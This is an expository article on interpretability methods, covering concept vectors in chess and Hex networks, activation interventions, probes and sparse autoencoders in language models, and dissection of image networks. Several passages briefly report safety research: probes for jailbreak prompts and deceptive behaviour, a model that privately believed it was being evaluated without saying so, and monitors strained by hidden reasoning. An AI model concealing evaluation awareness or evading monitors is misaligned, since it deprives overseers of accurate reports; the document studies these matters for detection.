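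The scoring also measures agreement with AlphaZero. This is a good standard when only one move keeps an advantage, as with the queen retreat to c1. In other positions, a second move might be just as good, and a player could score higher by learning which kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to choose.

Experts can clearly learn from machines' moves and evaluations alone, without concept vectors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Shin and colleagues that people have played better Go since superhuman programs appeared. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This measure was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008 and surged between 2016 and 2019, after AlphaGo's victory, bringing professionals'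 play closer to that of the programs. AlphaGo can't be the whole cause, because the rise began eight years before its victory.

This means that in the grandmaster study, AlphaZero's lines might have taught the players just as much if the researchers had chosen the positions in some other way. The researchers used the vectors to select and group the puzzles. To test whether this helped, one group of players could study puzzles grouped by concept while another studied equally difficult puzzles from AlphaZero's games in no particular order, and both groups could take the same final test. There are few world champions to recruit, but Schut and colleagues suggest that other players could take part if the teaching changed too.

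The paper presents the study as a proof of concept, which is the best way to read it. The results make it likely that top players can learn something from positions selected using AlphaZero's internal directions, but they don't establish whether the players learned the concepts those directions represent.

### From puzzles to conversation

AlphaZero can't explain its ideas in words, so the grandmasters had to work out each one from examples. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) describes a way to explain a chess network's moves in words. Like TCAV, the method uses linear classifiers to find directions for known chess concepts in a Leela network. It scores a position on each concept by the position's distance from the classifier's boundary. A language model then receives the concepts that matter most for a move and writes a commentary. This helps with concepts that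 humans and the network share, because people already have words for them.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin new words for concepts that only machines have. A familiar label such as "king safety" encourages people to assume that the machine's concept is the same as theirs, whereas a new word reminds them that it may differ. A new word can also replace a long explanation and combine with other words in a sentence.

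*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. The researchers trained only the new word's vector, so that the model replied with a single sentence when a prompt used the word to describe the answer wanted. When they asked the model for synonyms of the new word, its list included "lack". They call this a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the relevant effect on the model even though people would not guess the connection.

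Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose going further and having the model do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, the model converses with a person over many turns, tracks what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help them understand the model. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as probes, which examine the network's internals without the model taking part.

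In one of their imagined examples, which continues the AlphaZero study, a chess tutor built on a language model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", designs puzzles around the player's weak spots and answers questions. The grandmasters had no such tutor and couldn't ask, for example, why AlphaZero had rejected their own move. Schut and colleagues name that kind of exchange as a useful next step.

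The proposal also contains a more direct test of understanding than the one the grandmasters took. Let *f* be the machine's classification of whether a concept applies to an input. After the lesson, the person predicts *f* for new inputs, and the score is how often the predictions are correct. With AlphaZero, researchers could compute *f* from the concept vector and the tree search. They could mix prototypes of one concept with equally difficult positions that don't fit it, and ask the player to sort them. A player who had merely learned to distrust natural moves would find the right move more often but would fail to sort the positions. When no one can compute *f*, Kim and colleagues would measure practical results instead, such as whether a player's rating improves.

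Kim and colleagues present no experiment, and they accept that the approach suits only cooperative models. Because a deceptive model could leave out what people need to know, they recommend inspective methods where safety is at stake. Even honest models often can't explain their own behavior accurately. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent explanation need not reflect the computation behind an answer, and that results are hard to reproduce because they depend on the path the conversation takes. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that others can check. The sorting test would also offer some protection, since a persuasive but false account of a concept should lead to wrong predictions on new positions.

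## Testing whether a network uses a concept it encodes

Probes can recover the number of pieces each side has from every layer of AlphaZero's network. McGrath and colleagues found that this works even before training, when the weights are random and the network cannot be using the count to choose good moves. Probes succeed on the untrained network only because the input contains the count and the random layers don't destroy it.

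A trained network can encode information it does not use. Suppose unit 1 of a chess network tracks mobility and unit 2 tracks king safety, and the rest of the network scores a move as 3 × unit 1 + 0 × unit 2. A probe can read king safety perfectly from unit 2, but changing unit 2 does not affect the score.

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to examine its behavior. They can give it inputs that it can handle only by applying the concept. They can push its activations along the concept's direction and see how the output changes; TCAV's directional derivative measures this effect for very small pushes. They can also remove activations, or replace them with activations from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used the concept.

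If zeroing a unit that tracks a concept doesn't change the output, the network may still use the concept. Suppose two units track a threat identically and the next layer takes the larger of their activations. Setting either unit to zero then has no effect, because the other still supplies the same value.

### Hex positions that require a concept

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board, and the first to join their two edges with a chain of pieces wins. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied a version of AlphaZero trained on a 9×9 board. At 21 points during training, they examined nine patterns that human players recognise. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces separated by two empty cells, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

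For each pattern, the researchers trained linear probes on 2,500 generated boards. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same arbitrary way. This keeps the information but destroys the shapes, so the drop in accuracy gives the probe's selectivity.

The researchers also built 100 test positions per pattern. In a bridge test, White fills one of the two cells, and Black loses the game unless it fills the other. Two patterns needed a different test because they mark cells that a player should leave alone, such as a "dead" cell, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills it. For these patterns, the researchers let the program play on against itself and checked whether it wasted a move on such a cell.

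By the end of training, the program could use all the patterns that help to build a chain, and probes could detect them. But the two kinds of test disagreed in some respects:

- **Timing.** The program's play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues think that tree search finds the winning replies first, and the network then learns them because its training target is the search's choice. A program that passes with search switched on may therefore not yet encode the pattern in its network.
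- **Ladders.** These patterns run along the edge of the board. Probes detected them easily but had low selectivity, perhaps because there are few ways to arrange them. The program could still use them to win.

The results for dead cells are hard to interpret for another reason. The fully trained program still wasted moves in 25% of the tests for patterns to avoid, and probes for these patterns were also less accurate. But AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game, so a wasted move doesn't reduce its reward if it wins anyway. It may fail such a test because training gives it no incentive to avoid the pattern.

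Passing a test also doesn't prove that the program uses the concept. In every winning position, the program could have succeeded by blocking an opponent who was about to complete a chain, regardless of the pattern. Lovering and colleagues argue that the patterns still matter because the program's results differed somewhat between them. They did not check whether the program blundered on the same boards where its network failed to represent the pattern. A strong match would have linked the probe results to the program's play, though only as a correlation.

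### Amplifying a concept in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues changed AlphaZero's activations directly before using their method to look for concepts to teach grandmasters. They replaced a layer's activation vector *z* with a mixture of *z* and a concept vector *v*:

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

Here α is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the original vector to replace. Multiplying *v* by the ratio of lengths gives it the same length as *z*, and β then scales the result. Suppose *z* is (6, 8), *v* is (0, 2), α is 0.1 and β is 1. The first term is (5.4, 7.2) and the second is (0, 1), so the new vector is (5.4, 8.2).

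The puzzles came from the Strategic Test Suite, which has 100 positions for each theme, such as open files or knight outposts. Each position has a set of accepted moves that apply the theme. The researchers counted how often the policy's top move was in that set, with and without amplification, and reported the relative change, so a rise from 60 correct puzzles to 63 would count as 5%.

Amplifying the vectors could improve AlphaZero's score on the puzzles. The improvement was larger for vectors that more accurately ranked preferred lines above rejected ones in positions not used to fit them. This suggests that the accurate vectors captured something that affects AlphaZero's choice of move.

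The researchers settled on β = 0.01, so the added part is never longer than 1% of the original activation vector, *z*. That can still matter, because in a layer with 16,384 activations, a typical activation is about 0.8% of the vector's length, and a sparse concept vector concentrates its effect on a few of them. The formula also shrinks *z*, which could change the chosen move by itself. The comparison between vectors matters because this shrinkage is the same for all of them, so it can't easily explain why accurate vectors helped more.

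It is less clear that each vector represents its theme, because a vector fitted to preferred and rejected lines might partly represent good moves in general. Amplifying the "open files" vector on puzzles about knight outposts would test this. The experiment supports the method for finding vectors, but it used only themes that people had labelled, so it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the unlabelled concepts the grandmasters studied.

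### Deleting a piece from a language model's board

A language model trained on chess games receives only a list of moves, so a researcher can change its internal representation of the board without changing its input. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) did this for 5,000 positions. In each, the researcher found a piece that the model was about to move and altered the activations to delete it from that representation.

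Without the intervention, about 41% of the model's moves were legal on the board with the piece missing, and most of the illegal ones were attempts to move the missing piece. With it, the figure rose to 92% for a 16-layer model and 90% for an 8-layer one. This is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board, because most of its moves fit a board that its input did not describe. However, the intervention could also blur the model's representation of other pieces.

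### Swapping activations to find look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al.) used swaps to test whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network considers future moves. Like BT4, the network is a 15-layer transformer with a token for each square, and it ran without tree search. In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

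The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles. They discarded those that a weaker Leela network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also discarded those that the main network failed to solve, which left about 22,500. For each remaining puzzle, they made an altered position by changing a single piece or square, choosing a change that strongly affected the main network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's.

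They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, not counting the altered square or the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

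Two further experiments cut connections inside the network. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads carry information along the moves of a particular type of piece. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed. Blocking the heads for the piece that made the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

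Finally, a probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. This result alone would show only that the network encodes the move, but together with the targeted interventions, it is convincing evidence that the network uses look-ahead in these puzzles.

The experiment does not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play, because the puzzle selection favoured hard tactics, especially sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Cruz later found that the network uses similar internal mechanisms for moves further ahead.

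### When look-ahead finds the move but the network rejects it

Even a calculation that affects the output may not determine it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the same Leela network would choose after each layer. They removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the remaining activations through the policy output. The resulting policies became stronger with depth, from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 2,268 for the full network.

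The researchers call a puzzle forgotten if an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the full network did not. After filtering much as Jenner and colleagues had done, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead.

The network still looked ahead in these positions. Swapping activations on the third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output scored the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose.

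Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. To measure such preferences, they calculated how much each layer's policy would change a Stockfish concept on average:

Δc<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>m</sub> π<sub>ℓ</sub>(m) Δc<sub>m</sub>

Here π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the probability that layer ℓ's policy gives to move *m*, and Δ*c*<sub>m</sub> is how much that move changes the concept's score. Suppose a quiet move raises king safety by 10 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 40. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average change of 7 − 12 = −5. If a later layer gives them 90% and 10%, the average becomes 9 − 4 = +5. In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured attacking concepts, while the late layers increasingly favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

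The researchers then pushed the activations against these preferences. The best setting, which made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

This supports their explanation, but puzzles reward aggressive moves, so making any cautious player bolder might improve its score. The same setting solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no correct choice to restore. But it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, which suggests it did more than encourage aggression.

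The training target doesn't explain the override either. When the researchers ran the search that produces this target on forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. They think the network learned a preference that works in most games and also applied it in the rare positions where that preference is wrong.

### Changing one concept without changing others

McGrath and colleagues use a pinned queen to explain why it is hard to isolate a chess concept. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a queen on e2, and a black rook on e8 attacks the queen along an open file. The queen shields the king, so the queen cannot leave the file. With White to move, a researcher wants to change only whether Black can capture the queen.

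| Change to the board | Can the rook capture the queen? | Is the king in check? | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | None |
| Move the queen to d2 | No | Yes | The queen attacks different squares |
| Remove the rook | No | No | Black loses a rook |
| Add a white pawn on e4 | No | No | White gains a pawn and the file closes |

Moving the queen puts the king in check, and the other changes affect material. If AlphaZero then chooses a different move, any of these differences could have caused it.

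Researchers can instead leave the board alone and change the activations from which a probe reads the concept. This tests the slightly different question of whether the network uses the part of the activations that they believe encodes the concept. If the probe's direction also tracks check, the intervention will change the network's encoding of both. Even a direction that tracks only the concept may have the wrong effect if it was fitted to detect it, as in the earlier example of stripes and brightness.

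### Activations outside their normal range

McGrath and colleagues also warn that changing activations directly may put the network in a state far from any that occurred in training and make its later calculations incoherent. Suppose an activation *a* is normally between 0 and 8, and a later unit computes ReLU(*a* − 10). That unit normally outputs 0. Raising *a* to 15 makes it output 5, which may change the move. The experiment would then appear to show that the network uses the concept, although this effect never occurs in a real game.

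Some of these cases are easy to detect. AlphaZero's blocks keep every activation between 0 and 15, so an intervention that sets one to −3 or 20 creates a state the network could never reach. Values can also be normal individually but impossible together, which is harder to detect.

The size of the change also affects the result. When Schut and colleagues tried different values of β on two puzzle themes, the score in the policy layer was highest, at 59.4, with β = 0.01 and fell to 40.3 with β = 2, probably because the larger change disrupted the rest of the calculation.

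*The Weight of Silence* (2026) treats any single kind of intervention as weak evidence, because the effect may come from the corruption itself. It studies a chess model that produces four internal "thought" vectors before its move. One condition replaces all four with the same content-free vector. Another replaces them with random vectors of the original magnitude, to test whether their content matters when magnitude is unchanged. Other conditions set the vectors to zero or remove them, and a further control accounts for the shorter sequence after removal.

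Swapped activations are less likely to have abnormal values because they come from another real input. The combination can still be unnatural, since the activations for one square then describe a different position from those for the other 63. Jenner and colleagues also swapped activations on other squares, which creates the same kind of mismatch, and found much smaller effects. This helps to rule out the mismatch as the main cause of their result.

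## Concept directions in large language models

A large language model also turns its input into activation vectors, so the methods used on images and chess can be applied to it with few changes. Researchers fit probes to its activations, decompose them with sparse autoencoders, and change them to see what the model then writes. With a language model, they also have to choose which tokens' activation vectors to read. The output is open-ended text, which usually has no equivalent of the score for "zebra", so researchers often have another language model grade what the model writes during an intervention.

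### Fitting a direction from contrasting texts

To compare ways of finding and using concept directions, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, studied two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, their simplest method works like this:

1. Another model, GPT-4o mini, answers 72 instructions and works the concept into each answer.
2. The Gemma model answers 72 other instructions in its normal way.
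3. The researchers run both sets of texts through the Gemma model and record one layer's activations for every token.
4. They calculate the difference of means, the average for the concept texts minus the average for the ordinary ones, and scale it to length 1.

To detect the concept in a new text, they take the dot product of each token's vector *h* with the direction *w* and combine the results into one score. To steer the model, which means pushing its writing towards the concept, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while it writes:

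h′ = h + αw

With *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the activations (1, 1) become (4, 5). Stronger steering makes the model follow instructions less well, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on some instructions, then tested the best strength on others.

As with photographs, the direction represents whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples. Here GPT-4o mini wrote all the concept texts and Gemma wrote all the ordinary ones, so the direction may partly represent the difference between their writing styles. The test set also includes texts in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in another sense, which makes style less useful for recognizing the concept. For a concept about river banks, such a text might mention a bank that lends money.

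A classifier that only counted words scored an AUROC of 0.914 on this test, close to the 0.942 for the difference of means. AUROC is the chance that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Much of the task could therefore be done without looking at activations.

### No engine can label honesty

The chess engine Stockfish has code that can score king safety in any position by a fixed definition. Nobody has written such a function for honesty, because whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who says "The shop closes at six" is being honest if they believe it and dishonest if they don't, regardless of when the shop closes.

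A direction fitted to true and false statements might represent truth, or only what people commonly say. If researchers tell the model to lie in half of the examples, the direction might instead represent the instruction to lie.

When no program can compute the correct labels for a concept, they have to come from people, existing datasets or other language models, and they can be wrong even for simpler concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) checked 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset that labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, native English speakers had disagreed with 13%.

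The two sets of examples also often come from different sources. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, and found that only the harmless set contained questions. A probe for harmful intent could therefore have succeeded by detecting question marks. In a dataset used by Kantamneni and colleagues, text written by AI was more likely to end in a full stop than text written by people. The chess studies mostly avoided this problem because their code labelled positions from a single collection of games.

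### Simple directions against sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels, so they can be used when there is no one to supply them. However, the directions they find in a language model can't be checked against its own concepts, because no one has a list of those. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data generated from known features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

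Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes built from dictionary features outperform standard ones. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and compared five standard probing methods on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on test data. Adding dictionary probes to the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test accuracy. Dictionary probes also gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

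In their tests, how often dictionary probes beat the standard methods depended on how much of the text each could use. When both read only the last token of each text, the dictionary probes won on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text while the standard methods still read only the last token. Once the standard methods could also draw on the whole text, the dictionary probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

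Smith and colleagues expected dictionaries to help most on unfamiliar data, because a probe with only a few readable features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including some with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), then tested them on other datasets and new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new data. No single dictionary feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new data.

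The dictionary had also lost relevant information. Training the linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, instead of the original activations, lowered its AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new data. Smith and colleagues mention a similar result from Apollo Research, which found that linear probes beat dictionary probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, the task most closely related to honesty among these tests.

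*AxBench* compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering. For steering, a language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The three ratings were combined using their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the final score zero. The reported scores are averages over four layers in the two Gemma models.

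| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts almost equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. In the invented example of stripes and brightness, one direction was also best for detecting a concept and another for changing it.

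Dictionary features detected concepts much better when Wu and colleagues chose them using labelled examples instead of the features' existing descriptions, which a language model had written. Much of the poor detection was therefore due to the descriptions. Choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering, however.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated dictionaries. They named features by matching them with the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites' topics, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

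This shows that some dictionary features steer well, but not that a typical one does. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the *AxBench* descriptions, so the tags may have been easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and see its value in research rather than products.

Another recent test was less favourable to dictionary features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report an attempt to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. A difference of means calculated from the original activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while one calculated from dictionary features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap.

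### Why a dictionary can help with exploration and still lose

A probe is trained to detect one known concept and can use every unit in the layer. A sparse autoencoder has to divide everything in the layer into features before anyone has chosen a concept, so it may spread "harmful request" over separate features for violence, drugs and fraud. Any one of those features would then miss most of the examples.

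A specialised feature can also take over part of a general one, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for "animal" might stay inactive on the word "zebra" because the feature for "zebra" already includes the animal direction. Information can therefore be present even when the feature for it is inactive.

Other features are narrower than their names suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that represented the English expression "living room" rather than the idea of a living room. It detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

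A list of separate features is useful, however, when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues found the question-mark problem by looking at which features differed most between their two datasets, and they doubt they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. They removed the problem before comparing the methods, so the linear probe benefited from a discovery made with the dictionary.

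A dictionary feature similarly revealed errors in the CoLA dataset. The feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA labelled as grammatical. It was more accurate on these mislabelled sentences than a probe that had been trained on CoLA's labels and had learned from some of the errors.

Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same problems without a dictionary. For the AI-written text, they ran an ordinary probe over a large collection of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Dictionaries are therefore not essential for this work, though they can separate patterns that a single probe would mix together.

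After their results, Smith and colleagues deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders but kept them for exploration. In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly.

### Days of the week form a circle

These comparisons mostly treat a concept as a single direction. This can fail for the days of the week, which some language models represent in a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97).

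A linear probe can still detect each day. The dot product with Wednesday's direction is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and lower for the other days, so a cut-off at 0.8 picks out only Wednesday. A researcher who tested the days one at a time would find seven directions that each detect a day, and might not notice that the days form a cycle.

The circle matters more for interventions. Adding Wednesday's direction to Monday's activations gives (0.78, 0.97), which points towards Tuesday and lies about 25% further from the centre than any real day. "Two days later" has no fixed direction either, because moving from Monday to Wednesday requires adding (−1.22, 0.97), while moving from Tuesday to Thursday requires adding (−1.52, −0.35). A rotation by two-sevenths of a full turn works for every day.

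The circle lies in a flat plane, so two directions together capture it completely. It is evidence against the idea of one direction per concept, but not against linear methods in general. Surfaces that curve through many dimensions are harder to deal with. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Engels and colleagues as evidence that some structures that matter to a model's computation are neither one-dimensional nor linear. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) also describes geometric structure behind a counting task.

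Specht and colleagues treat clusters of activation vectors, rather than directions, as concepts. For each layer, they take the vectors of 100,000 tokens, compress them to 50 dimensions with a non-linear method, and search for dense clusters of any shape.

Across layers and models, a median of 45% of tokens belonged to a cluster. The share was about 65% in early layers and 40% in later ones. The clustering doesn't assume linearity, but it still leaves many activations unexplained. The study uses the clusters to compare layers and models, so it doesn't show whether the clusters affect a model's output.

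### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only the concepts researchers choose to test for, and someone still has to name the features in a dictionary. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible approach, in which a language model learns to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Its training examples pair activations with questions and answers. The answers are a form of label that also has to be supplied, and *LatentQA* generates them automatically.

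In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for such answers by training two copies of the model together. The verbalizer turns an activation vector into a description, and the reconstructor predicts the vector from the description alone. Both are trained to reduce the reconstruction error. The method works like a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of active features.

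Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description of it directly. Instead, they check how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description. This check is incomplete because a description might contain a false statement that the reconstructor ignores, or the two copies of the model might come to use some words in a way that misleads human readers. Training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or true.

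Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested how informative the descriptions were. In three Claude models, the descriptions revealed more as training went on, such as a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. The researchers also had AI agents investigate a model that had been trained to misbehave, and agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using other methods. This result is stronger evidence than good reconstruction because the researchers knew what the agents were supposed to find.

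Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions pointed to cases where the model believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts in a layer as a list of tokens. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes with each activation, like the gradient in TCAV but for many outputs. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to get one linear map per layer.

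Some positions give very noisy results, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, fit a Jacobian to each group and largely discard the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, their version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. It is still a single linear map for each layer, so linear methods remain useful even though some concepts are curved.

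These tools have become more important because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what a model writes. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be its main defence.

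## How architecture, size and training affect the match with human concepts

Most of the studies so far examined only one or two networks, so they can't show whether a different design would have held the same concepts. Several groups have each applied one test to many image networks that differ in architecture, size or training. They disagree about which networks are easiest to understand, mainly because their tests measure different things.

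### Counting the concepts in a layer

Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection, which matches single units to labelled concepts, to the last convolutional layer of five architectures. They counted the concepts with at least one matching unit, so ten units for "dog" count once. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Freiesleben gives a figure of about a quarter of Broden's 1,197 concepts, which would put ResNet's total at roughly 300.

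The higher counts in deeper networks may reflect the width of their layers as well as depth. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, VGG's has 512 and ResNet's has 2,048. When the researchers divided each count by the number of units, VGG ranked highest. They acknowledge that the plain count may favour large networks.

Researchers tested the effect of width by removing AlexNet's top layers and tripling its last convolutional layer to 768 units. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original, but many more concepts had a matching unit. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few. Either AlexNet can't separate any more concepts, or recognising scenes doesn't require them.

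The kind of concept a unit responds to depends on how deep its layer is in the network. In the first layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, 36 of the 57 units that people could describe responded to colours and two to objects. In the fifth layer, 12 of the 194 describable units responded to colours and 114 to objects.

### Training data and training methods

Networks trained to recognise scenes matched more concepts than networks of the same architecture trained to recognise objects. Zhou and colleagues think this is because a scene contains many objects, so detecting the objects in a kitchen helps a network recognise it as a kitchen.

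They also examined networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaws made from photographs. Nearly all were versions of AlexNet. These networks had many units for textures but few for objects, and the task affected which concepts their units matched. A network that learned to colour in grey pictures had almost no colour units, since its input contained no colour. One that learned to match pictures with sounds had some units for objects, perhaps because recognising people and cars helps to predict their sounds.

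A ResNet trained to write captions developed many object units, although its only labels were sentences. These results support McGrath and colleagues' suspicion that image networks contain human concepts partly because people supplied the labels. But units for some parts and objects appear even without labels.

Zhou and colleagues then retrained the scene-recognising AlexNet with small changes. Dropout switches off random units during training, and batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread.

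| Version of AlexNet | Accuracy | Effect on matched concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Three new random starts | about 50.0% | Similar number |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | More textures, fewer objects |
| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | Far fewer |

They suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its activation space during training. The rotation experiment showed that this can spread concepts over several units without affecting accuracy. However, batch normalisation alone doesn't determine how well a network matches human concepts, because ResNet and DenseNet both use it and still matched the most concepts.

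Units for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 pictures each. Some units changed their concept during training, such as two that first detected roads and later detected cars and airplanes. After a network trained on objects continued training on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. Most of the other 117 switched to a concept that looked similar, such as one that changed from white dogs to waterfalls.

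### Asking people to predict a unit's response

A unit can be easy to understand without matching a label in Broden. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, therefore tested whether people could predict what units respond to. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. They randomly chose 84 units from many layers of each model.

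In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The participant then saw two new pictures, one of each kind, and chose the one that activated the unit more, so random guessing would be right half the time. About 30 people judged each unit, and the study collected more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks.

With natural photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. The newest architectures, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), scored below GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. The researchers had defined a practically relevant difference as ten percentage points, and they reported none.

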